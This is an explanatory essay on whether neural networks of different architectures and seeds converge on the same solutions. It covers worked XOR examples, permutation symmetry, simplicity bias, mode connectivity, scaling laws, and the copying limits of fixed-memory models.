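# Do differently built neural networks learn the same solutions, and when must we look inside them?

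## What does it mean for two networks to have found the same solution?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers. A simple rule adjusts them automatically, a little at a time, until the network's answers come close to the answers in a body of data. Image classifiers and the language models behind chatbots are both made this way.

Two networks that differ in size, layout or only their random starting point often reach the same test score, and researchers disagree about what this means. Some take it as a sign that training leads to much the same result whatever the network, so that data and computing power matter and the inner workings do not. Others think that networks with equal scores can work quite differently inside, and that nobody can predict their failures without studying those workings. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also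 arises because people use "same" to describe scores, behaviour, internal activity or the procedure a network carries out.

### Networks and the rule that trains them

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a picture or codes for the words of a sentence, and passes it through a series of layers. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the usual definition of a layer, which turns a list of numbers x into σ(Wx + b). W is a table of numbers that multiplies the input, b is a list of numbers added to the result, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each number that comes out of a layer belongs to one neuron, and layers between the input and the output are "hidden". The entries of W and b are the network's weights.

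A network's architecture is its fixed layout, meaning the number and width of its layers and the connections between them. An engineer chooses it before training. Most language models today use the transformer architecture. It alternates layers like the one above with "attention" layers, which mix information between positions in a text.

Training also needs a number to reduce. This is the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the data, averaged over the training examples. The rule that reduces it is gradient descent, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write in one line:

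θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is all the weights together, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. Training repeatedly calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then moves each one slightly in that direction.

The simplest case has one weight w, which multiplies the input, and one training example, in which the input 1 should give 2. With squared error, the loss is (w − 2)². If w starts at 0, the loss is 4 and its slope is −4, so a small increase in w lowers the loss. With η at 0.1, the rule moves w to 0.4, where the loss is 2.56. The next step moves w to 0.72, and later steps bring it closer to 2. Training a large model repeats this arithmetic over billions of weights, usually with the slope estimated from a small batch of examples at each step.

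People call the rule dumb because each step depends on the local slope of the loss, and nothing in the formula refers to grammar, chess or whatever else the network is supposed to learn. A programmer who writes a sorting routine knows what sorting is and picks a method, but gradient descent involves no such choice. Still, some method for the task has to end up in the weights if the loss is to fall. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Researchers can record every weight and every slope throughout training, as Simon and colleagues point out, but they lack a simple account of how it all interacts.

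The result is also not unique. Levine notes that a large network has a vast number of weight settings that fit its training examples perfectly, and that these settings produce very different outputs on other inputs. Gradient descent finds one of them, and which one it finds may depend on the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the examples.

### Why equal weights are the wrong test

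Comparing the weights from two training runs is not a reliable way to check whether they found the same solution. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show why.

The task is XOR ("exclusive or"): given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and otherwise 0. This network does it:

output = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The first hidden neuron adds the inputs. The second adds them and subtracts 1, so on these inputs it is active only when both are 1. Its outgoing weight of −2 then cancels the first neuron's contribution of 2. Listing each neuron's two incoming weights, the constant it adds and its outgoing weight gives (1, 1, 0, 1) for the first neuron and (1, 1, −1, −2) for the second.

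If we swap the two neurons along with their connections, the list of weights becomes (1, 1, −1, −2) followed by (1, 1, 0, 1), so four of the eight numbers change. But the network still performs the same calculation, because its output is a sum of two terms and their order doesn't matter. The output for every input is the same, and so is the loss. The hidden activity also stays the same except for its order, so the input (1, 1) now produces (1, 2) instead of (2, 1). Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) observe in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that reordering neurons changes neither the distances nor the angles between the activity patterns for different inputs.

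Mathematicians call this permutation symmetry. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) gives the general rule for fully connected networks: exchanging any two neurons in the same hidden layer leaves the training objective unchanged. Ten distinct neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, and real layers have thousands of neurons. ReLU networks have a further freedom, since one can multiply everything that flows into a neuron by 10, divide its outgoing weight by 10 and get the same function back. So two runs could find the same solution in every sense anyone cares about and still have weights that look unrelated. (And if the two networks have different architectures, their weights may not line up for comparison at all.)

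### Four levels of sameness

Better tests compare what the weights do. Two trained networks can be the same at any of four levels:

1. They have equal loss: on average they are equally far from the data.
2. They have equal outputs: each gives the same answer as the other to the same input. This may hold only on familiar inputs, meaning those from the same source as the training data, or on all inputs, which is a much stronger demand.
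3. They have similar representations. A representation is the pattern of internal activity that an input produces, and two networks represent things similarly if inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other.
4. They have the same mechanism: they get from input to output by the same sequence of internal steps.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) propose a similar scheme, modelled on the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis for the brain. They separate function, algorithm and representation, and add implementation, meaning whether individual parts, such as single neurons, do the same specialised job in different models. They also warn that sameness at any of these levels is usually a matter of degree.

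A second XOR network shows how the levels come apart:

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

This network takes the difference between its inputs, whereas the first network adds them. The table compares the "sum network" and the "difference network" on the four training inputs and on one input that neither was trained on.

| Input | Correct answer | Sum network: hidden activity | Output | Difference network: hidden activity | Output |
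|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (2, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (½, ½) | undefined | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Both networks have a loss of exactly zero and give identical outputs on the training inputs, but they give opposite answers on (½, ½). The sum network has the same hidden activity for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but different activity for (0, 0) and (1, 1), while the difference network does the reverse. Training can also produce such pairs. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights and got six distinct solutions. These fell into two families that compute different functions, and the representations of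 one family were nearly uncorrelated with those of the other.

Two networks that give the same outputs on all inputs have equal loss on any dataset. If their outputs match on familiar inputs, their loss is equal on those inputs but may differ on others. Equal loss does not imply equal outputs, even on the training data. For example, a network whose answers are always 0.1 too high has the same squared error as one whose answers are always 0.1 too low.

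Equal outputs do not imply similar representations, even if the outputs agree on every possible input. For example, we can add the two hidden neurons of the sum network to the difference network and give them outgoing weights of zero, so that they cannot affect the output. We can then multiply their incoming weights and added numbers by 100. The enlarged network still computes exactly what the difference network computes, but its hidden activity is now almost entirely that of the sum network. Theiss and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Given enough neurons, we can make a network's representation arbitrarily close to that of another network, even one that computes an entirely different function, without changing any output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows much the same freedom in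 two-layer linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear step σ. In one of its examples, the network solves its task perfectly while the hidden activity for the various items forms the shape of an elephant.

These results concern which networks can exist, and training may well avoid the strange ones. For example, a neuron with huge incoming weights and no effect is wasteful. When Theiss and colleagues consider only the networks with the smallest weights among those related by such symmetries, a single geometry remains under certain conditions. Braun and colleagues find that a linear network must adopt a representation fitted to its task to withstand noise in its weights, but not to withstand noise in its inputs or to do well on new data. The right extra condition can therefore tie representation to function.

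Two networks can also produce the same outputs by different mechanisms. Sorting programs do this: one inserts each item into its place, another splits the list and merges the sorted halves, and both return the same result for every list. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) proves that every network that feeds its activity back into itself has a twin without feedback whose outputs match at any chosen delay, so no number of input–output trials at that delay could tell them apart.

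The reverse implications mostly fail too. Two networks can have similar representations but use them differently. If we keep the sum network's hidden layer but change its outgoing weights from (1, −2) to (1, −1), it computes "or" instead of "exclusive or"; with (0, 1) it computes "and". Following Klabunde and colleagues, we can say that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final step accounts for the whole difference. Networks that carry out exactly the same steps from start to finish do have equal outputs. But researchers who speak of "the same mechanism" often mean the same general method with different details, and those details can make the outputs differ.

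Anyone who claims that two networks found the same solution also needs to say what differed between them. Gurnee and colleagues treat a change of seed as the smallest change, so the similarity between networks that differ only in seed is a rough upper bound on the similarity to expect when the architecture or the data differ as well.

### Weak and strong universality

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who use a trained network's weights and activity to work out its mechanisms, discuss these questions under the term "universality". Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions. Weak universality is the claim that separately trained models arrive at the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, though they may encode them in different representations. Strong universality is the claim that the representations themselves approach a shared form.

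The definitions of strong and weak universality have changed slightly. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) defined strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits appear in all models trained in similar ways. Features are the properties a network encodes, and circuits are the connected parts that compute with them. Weak universality was the claim that models share common principles, but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. Under either wording, weak universality could be true and strong universality false. This matters in practice because, if only weak universality holds, an expert who has analyzed one model knows what kind of thing to look for in the next but may have to find it from scratch.

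### Two positions

People who expect convergence argue that if the training rule only follows the slope of the loss, and the data determine the shape of that loss, then any sufficiently flexible network should end up reflecting the data more than its own construction. Two networks may still differ neuron by neuron, but on this view those differences can safely be averaged over, much as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Simon and colleagues hope for a theory of roughly this sort, which would predict coarse statistics of training and leave out most detail, since a theory as detailed as the network itself would be of little use. They expect it to support the study of mechanisms, not replace it. The outlook also fits *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computation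 eventually do best. The essay gives advice about research strategy and doesn't describe what networks look like inside, but it does suggest that effort spent on inner details is often misplaced.

People who want to look inside networks can accept nearly all of this as far as the loss is concerned, but they worry about differences that the loss doesn't measure. Levine argues that two networks with equally low loss can behave differently on inputs unlike any in their training, depending on the algorithm each one learned. The standard safeguard is a held-out test, made of examples kept back from training, but it cannot separate two such networks if those examples come from the same source as the training data. Barez and colleagues see mechanistic analysis as most needed where someone must establish that a model lacks some ability, or guarantee its behaviour beyond the inputs tested. They still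 consider ordinary testing indispensable and say it takes fewer resources, and they concede that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete.

The two XOR networks have the same loss and give the same outputs on all four familiar inputs, but they use different mechanisms and give different outputs at (½, ½). Whether they reached the same solution depends on which of these we compare, so each side can be right. The two sides disagree about unfamiliar inputs, where one expects the remaining differences to be small and the other expects some of them to be dangerous. Logic alone cannot settle this disagreement, because networks with equal loss could differ in every other respect, and whether trained networks do depends on which of the many available solutions gradient descent tends to reach.

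## Why would gradient descent reach similar solutions in different networks?

The case for convergence starts from how little a designer puts into a network. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. The code contains nothing about balloons, so a network must learn from its data that they are rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. By contrast, a programmer could write down the three rules needed for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe. Most of what people know about the world is more like the facts about balloons, so Lillicrap and Kording conclude that most of the information in a working model comes from the world.

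Sutton reaches a similar view from the history of the field. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search and made little use of human ideas about chess, and he describes a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and vision. He concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should build in only general methods for finding that complexity. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) observe that convolutional networks, one of Sutton's examples of success with little built-in knowledge, have since largely given way to methods with even less.

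Neither essay claims that two networks end up alike, but *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) comes closer. It compares training to evolution, describing both as "mindless" fitting processes whose products look designed but mostly reflect the structure of the world. It supports this with an experiment in which researchers trained the same network twice on the same images, once with correct labels and once with shuffled ones. The network fitted both sets almost perfectly, but it could classify new images only after training on the correct labels. Since the architecture and the training rule were the same both times, the difference must have come from the data.

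The boldest statement of the position is a short blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (Betker, 2023). After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, Betker wrote that nearly every model with enough weights and training time converges to the same point on a given dataset. For example, large convolutional image generators produced the same images as transformers. He concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and that architecture only affects how efficiently computing power is used to fit the dataset. But the post gives no measurements, and "enough" is vague. If two architectures gave different results, one could always reply that one of them needed more training.

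Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) applies the idea to future AI systems. Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had argued that the space of possible minds is very wide. Pope replies that the minds people could build in the near future occupy a small part of it. Because learning processes are much simpler than data, he expects systems to differ less in architecture or training rule than in their training data, which for most of them will be human text. He also cites an experiment that trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers in a network with nearly 30 million, and takes this as a sign that separately trained models vary little inside. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because two training runs could each succeed by adjusting 40 numbers and still reach different solutions.

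All of this makes convergence plausible without explaining how it would happen. Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic about the loss.

### The data fix the best possible output

Language models usually train on the cross-entropy loss. For each example, this is −ln q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the answer that actually occurred. Suppose that after some phrase the next word is A in 70% of cases and B in 30%, which we can write as p = (0.7, 0.3). A network that outputs the probabilities q then has an average loss of

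H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ splits this into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The term −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the data. It measures how unpredictable the next word is, and no network can reduce it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

If the network outputs q = (0.6, 0.4), its loss is −0.7 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.4 = 0.6325 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy accounts for 0.6109 of this and the KL divergence for 0.0216. The network could eliminate the KL divergence by outputting (0.7, 0.3), but no change to its output could reduce the entropy.

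The derivation does not depend on the architecture, so any network flexible enough to output (0.7, 0.3) has the same best output, whether or not it is a transformer. This is the most solid part of the case for convergence.

As in the XOR discussion, equal loss does not imply equal outputs here. A network that gives A a probability of 79% has a loss of 0.633, almost the same as the one that gives it 60%. But if both losses fall towards the entropy, 0.6109, both probabilities have to approach 70%. Pinsker's inequality implies that if a network's loss on an input exceeds the entropy by ε, its probability for any answer is off by at most √(ε/2). The 60% network's excess of 0.0216 allows an error of up to 0.104, and its actual error is 0.1. To guarantee an error below 0.01, the excess has to be below 0.0002. Nobody knows the true entropy of human text, so we can't tell from a real language model's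 loss how close it is to the entropy.

A bigger problem is that the 70% and 30% in the example assumed that the phrase occurs often, but most long passages occur once in the training data, if at all. For a passage that occurs once, a network gets the lowest training loss by assigning 100% probability to the continuation it was trained on. The training loss doesn't directly constrain what the network predicts for a new passage.

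Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return another. Suppose a learner knows that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and must predict what 0 gives. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit these observations, about 288 quintillion, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer. Most people would say 0, because "return the input" fits all three observations. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, also fits them and gives 9. The observations give no reason to prefer either rule. This is a case of the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which imply that any learner that does better than chance on new inputs must have some bias of its own.

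Hasson and colleagues show the same thing in a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons, which they trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with x between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range about as well as the true formula, but poorly outside it. Their remedy is to collect data so widely that few inputs fall outside the training range. This reasonably explains why large datasets help, but not what happens to the inputs that still fall outside.

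Training data cannot ensure that two networks generalize to new inputs in similar ways. The argument that networks converge therefore depends on their sharing a bias toward certain solutions.

### Simple functions fill more of weight space

The leading candidate explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to fit data with simpler functions than they could have used. One possible reason for this bias is that far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complex ones.

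Suppose a network has two inputs and ten hidden neurons. Each neuron has four numbers, as in the XOR networks, and each number can take ten values, one of which is zero. If a function needs only one neuron, the other nine can be switched off by setting their outgoing weights to zero. Their remaining 27 numbers can then take any values, which gives 10²⁷ settings. Any of the ten neurons can be the one left on, which brings the total to 10²⁸. A function that requires all 40 numbers to be exactly right, apart from the order of the neurons, has only 3,628,800 settings, one for each ordering. Picking weights at random would therefore produce the one-neuron function more than 10²¹ times as often.

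If this is the main source of the bias, gradient descent hardly matters: choosing at random among the weights that fit the training data should work nearly as well. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this idea. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual small-batch version of the rule.) They used tasks with two possible labels and proceeded in three steps:

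1. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starting weights, stopping each one when it got every training example right.
2. They recorded the labels each copy gave to a fixed set of test inputs, treated each pattern of labels as one function, and counted how often training reached it.
3. They estimated how often random weights would produce the same function, given that they fit the training data. Direct sampling would have taken too long, so they used Gaussian processes, which describe the functions that very wide random networks compute.

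The two probabilities matched closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, across several variants of gradient descent and datasets including small image sets and film reviews. Different functions' probabilities under random weights varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found the few most probable functions, which were simple and had low error. Smaller differences remained; for example, the choice of optimiser slightly changed how often training reached each function.

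Chiang and colleagues (2023) actually ran the random search in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. Their "guess-and-check" method redraws every weight at random until the network classifies all its training examples correctly. According to their slides, the network had more than 10,000 weights and had to tell apart two classes of image after 2 to 32 training examples. Bad solutions existed, since the same network could fit the training examples perfectly while getting 10,000 test images wrong. Yet guess-and-check found networks that did about as well on the test as those trained with SGD.

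The comparison covered only networks with similar training loss after their weights were rescaled. Most of the guessed networks had higher losses, and according to the slides, SGD would do "much much better" without this matching. The experiments also had to be tiny, because if a random network labelled each image by a coin toss, fitting 32 images would take about four billion guesses. For larger datasets, Chiang and colleagues used other searches that avoid gradients but improve step by step. These also generalised about as well as SGD, but they don't directly test the idea that good solutions simply take up more room, a limitation acknowledged in the slides. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) has similar evidence from a larger image classifier, which did far better than a linear model with each of 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient ones.

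Recent theory supports part of this picture. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, analyse what they call the "dumbest possible" learner, which picks uniformly at random among all bounded weight settings that fit the data. Suppose the network has width W and depth D, while a smaller one with width w and depth d could explain the data. They prove that with n training examples the chance of a wrong answer on a new input is, with high probability, at most of order

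wdWD / n

up to logarithmic factors. The proof works much like the counting example above, since one small network can sit inside the large one in a huge number of ways. For a network 1,000 wide and 10 deep, and an explanation 10 wide and 2 deep, the numerator is 200,000, while the network has over nine million weights. (The constants and logarithms could make the real requirement much larger.) A version of the result survives even if an adversary corrupts some of the training labels.

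Random choice does not always do so well. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified setting where a network multiplies a chain of matrices, guess-and-check gets worse as the matrices get wider and better as the chain gets deeper. Chiang and colleagues, by contrast, had found that their image classifiers improved with width. Gradient descent therefore probably adds something that random choice does not in at least some networks, and how much it adds probably depends on their width and depth.

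If a random search does nearly as well as gradient descent, the bias comes mainly from how weights translate into functions, which Mingard and colleagues explicitly say depends on the architecture. They found that adding one common kind of layer to a convolutional network made it more likely to reach the function with the lowest error. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reproduced Chiang's result with a different loss function, but not with an "unbiased learner", an architecture the researchers had designed to lack the usual preference for simple functions. The evidence fits the claim that ordinary architectures are similar enough to share a bias, but the claim that a simple rule reaches the same result in any network is too strong.

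Even ordinary architectures don't fully share a bias toward simple solutions. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work on small logical functions in which transformers had such an extreme simplicity bias that researchers could construct noisy datasets on which they failed to learn. It also mentions networks with special activation functions that are biased toward complex solutions. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the literature uses inequivalent definitions of simplicity, one of which concerns the tendency to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. Two networks could both be biased toward simple functions and still learn different ones, if what is simple for one is not simple for the other.

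The amount of data also matters. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression, where a solution's total length is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per example to correct, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.1 bits per example to correct. The shortcut has the shorter total up to 2,250 examples, and the better rule does after that. Marty and colleagues report that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark followed the same sequence of solutions as ideal compressors that minimize this total. A shared simplicity bias can thus lead many networks to the same solution, but that solution may be a bad one if there is too little data.

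### Are separate solutions really separate?

Another argument comes from the shape of the loss, which we can think of as the height of a landscape with one position for every setting of the weights. Training runs that start in different places usually finish far apart, but the low points they reach often seem to lie in one long valley. In 2018 Garipov and colleagues found that they could join pairs of independently trained image classifiers by a simple curve, or even two straight segments, along which the loss stayed low. Researchers call this mode connectivity.

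A single straight line between two trained networks usually crosses a region of high loss. Part of that barrier arises only because the networks order their neurons differently. Suppose we average the weights of the sum network for XOR with those of its twin, in which the two hidden neurons have swapped places. Both neurons become (1, 1, −½, −½), and the outputs on the four training inputs are 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 when they should be 0, 1, 1 and 0. The mean squared error is 1.69. If we undo the swap before averaging, the error is zero.

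Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) does this for real networks. It searches for the reordering of one network's neurons that best matches the other's, then draws the straight line between the two networks. For two independently trained image classifiers, the barrier disappeared, so by this test the networks differed mostly in the order of their neurons. However, this worked fully only when the networks were much wider than usual, and the paper also includes a constructed example in which no reordering removes the barrier.

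The two XOR solutions are another such case. The mean squared error halfway between the sum network and the difference network is 0.53, however we pair their neurons. Trained language models can show the same pattern. Juneja and colleagues reported in 2022 that text classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model fell into clusters. Loss stayed low along straight lines between models in the same cluster, but there were barriers between clusters. On unfamiliar sentences, models in some clusters relied more on which words appeared, while those in others relied more on syntax.

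If an unbroken path of low loss connects two networks, every network along it does well on the data that defined the loss. The two networks could still treat other inputs differently, so the path is weaker evidence that they learned the same solution than it may seem.

### What a low average loss leaves open

Each of these arguments is about a network's outputs, or about the loss that depends on them. The cross-entropy formula includes the probabilities a network produces but not the steps that produced them. Mingard and colleagues say two networks have found the same function if they give the same labels to the test inputs. Madhow and Wang's proof for corrupted labels adds an imaginary component that memorises the corrupted examples, but they do not expect the randomly chosen network to contain anything like it.

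Simplicity bias probably closes this gap in some cases, since a simple function may have only a few simple implementations. But both XOR networks have two hidden neurons, so a preference for fewer neurons could not choose between them. For some stripped-down models, such as deep linear networks, theorists can follow training closely enough to settle these questions, and Simon and colleagues hope that such cases will guide a more general theory. Lillicrap and Kording, writing about brains, are less hopeful that we can average over the details as we do for a gas, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep no record of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of a lifetime. They recommend studying how networks learn because they doubt that anyone can describe the result compactly. If they are right, a trained network may be hard to understand, but that gives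 no reason to think that two trained networks work alike.

The arguments also concern averages, which can hide large errors on rare inputs. Suppose one input in a million is of a particular kind, and on that kind a network's loss is 5 nats higher than it could be. An extra 5 nats means that the probability of the right answer is about 148 times too low, say 0.6% where it should be 90%. The effect on the average loss is

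5 × 0.000001 = 0.000005 nats

A network's loss would rise by the same amount if it gave a probability of 70.14% instead of the correct 70% on every input. No one would notice such a difference, and a test set of 100,000 examples has about a 90% chance of containing no input of the rare kind.

Networks can still learn rare inputs. A large network may have room for them, and the gradient still slightly favors learning them. With 10,000 such kinds of input, failing on all of them would add 0.05 nats to the average loss, more than twice the KL divergence in the earlier example, so training does push a network to handle most of them. But it puts little pressure on the network to handle any particular one, and two networks that each fail on a different hundred would have the same average loss.

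## Does architecture still matter once data and compute are large?

Betker gave no measurements for his claim that architecture only affects efficiency, but several groups have compared architectures directly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary. The loss fell as a power of the number of weights, N:

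L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant, so doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The network's shape mattered far less. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had little effect, and a model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers. By the formula above, removing about a third of the weights would also raise the loss by 3%. That difference is not negligible, but it is small in a study where the largest model was two million times the size of the smallest. Only networks with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions clearly deviated from the trend.

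*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) compares two architectures that differ more than a wide transformer differs from a deep one. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to mix information between them. Smith and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well, although many researchers had believed that transformers would do better once the dataset was large enough. They trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet, a standard classification test. Their best network reached 90.4% accuracy after about 110,000 core-hours of pretraining on Google's TPU chips. Published vision transformers had reached 90.2% and 90.3% after an estimated 120,000 and 130,000 core-hours on the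 same chips.

The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, since the transformers trained on a slightly smaller version of the image collection and the convolutional networks suited those chips. The conclusion also applies only to "sensibly designed" models, which Smith and colleagues define as expressive enough and able to pass stable gradients through their layers. Still, two quite different designs reached nearly the same accuracy with nearly the same amount of computation.

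In *Scaling Laws*, an MIT lecture, Isola (2024) offers a hypothesis about why this happens. Suppose the data vary in only d independent ways, and a network approximates a smooth function by dividing this d-dimensional space into N small cubes and fitting a flat piece in each. Each cube then has side N^(−1/d). The error of a flat piece grows with the square of the side, so the squared error shrinks as N^(−4/d). The exponent depends on the data through d, but not on the architecture. This fits measurements on vision models well, but for transformers it gives only a bound.

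### Does equal loss bring equal abilities?

People use language models to answer questions and do tasks, so how loss relates to ability matters more than the loss itself. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied this relation in *LLMs on the Line*, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). For each checkpoint, they plotted the loss on general text against the loss on the correct answers to test questions. Checkpoints from one training setup fell along a smooth curve. They then changed one part of the setup at a time, retrained, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the same curve.

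Changing the training data moved the curve a lot, changing the architecture moved it only slightly, and changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings hardly moved it. The two main architectures were Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which reads a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. The table compares models with about 420 million weights after roughly 8 billion tokens of training.

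| Training data | Loss on held-out text from the same source: Mamba | Llama | Average loss on test questions: Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 2.90 | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.17 | 3.17 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Switching architecture changes the average test loss by at most 0.16, while switching the training data from FineWeb-Edu to C4 changes it by 0.74 for Llama and 0.87 for Mamba. The gap between architectures can be larger on individual tests. For example, the two models trained on FineWeb-Edu had losses of 5.27 and 5.73 on easy school science questions.

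Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that current architectures may have very similar biases, but leave open whether the models also represent information in similar ways. Their results are good evidence for convergence in the abilities they tested. However, the tests were short questions about common sense, science and general knowledge, and none required a model to find something in a long document.

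### How much efficiency came from architecture?

Two architectures can lie on the same loss-to-loss curve and still need very different amounts of computation to reach a given point on it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before transformers. Like Mamba, an LSTM processes its input in order and keeps a fixed-size memory. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4, so the gap between these architectures grew with scale. By contrast, undoing several improvements made to transformers since 2017 increased the computation needed by roughly the same factor at every scale tested.

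Extending these trends to the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from LSTMs to early transformers saved a factor of 352, out of a total of 3,360 for all the improvements they could account for. Efficiency gains multiply, so they calculate shares on a logarithmic scale:

ln 352 / ln 3,360 ≈ 0.72

By this estimate, one change of architecture accounted for 72% of the gains. But their largest network had only 29 million weights, so the factor of 352 comes from extending a line over several powers of ten, and a small error in the line's slope would change it greatly. They also acknowledge that better tuning might help LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale.

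Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, seem at first to find the opposite. They trained models using combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then measured scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 arithmetic operations per training run, switching from the oldest data to the newest improved scores as much as using 12.0 times as much computation, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to using only 3.7 times as much. The two effects were largely independent, since adding one number for the recipe and one for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores.

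The two results are compatible because the second study compared only transformer recipes, all from after the move away from LSTMs. Patel and Han also warn that their runs were small, and that many newer designs mainly help by preventing very large training runs from breaking down. A comparison at a scale where the old recipe still works cannot measure that benefit.

Kaplan and colleagues had already found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later tokens. This suggests that the difference lies in how the two architectures use earlier tokens.

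### Why a fixed memory cannot copy a long text

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) isolated this difference with the simple task of reading a string and then writing it out again. They considered any model that keeps a fixed-size memory, updates it after each token, and calculates its output from that memory alone. This class includes LSTMs and Mamba.

Suppose the memory holds 10 bits, which gives it 1,024 possible states, and the strings are made of random letters from a 26-letter alphabet. There are 676 strings of two letters, so each one can have its own state. But there are 17,576 strings of three letters, and some of them must leave the memory in the same state. From then on the model writes the same thing for all of them, so it can copy at most one string per state. That is 1,024 strings, or 5.8%. For four letters the limit is 0.2%. With S possible states,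 D letters and strings of length L, the share of strings copied correctly is at most

S / D^L

A model with a fixed-size memory mostly fails to copy random strings beyond some length, regardless of its training, its number of weights, or the rule that updates its memory.

Attention avoids this limit because it keeps a record of every earlier token. For each token, an attention layer stores a "key", a list of numbers to match against, and a "value", the information to pass on. The layer then computes a "query" for the current position and compares it with all the keys. The values whose keys match best contribute most to the layer's output.

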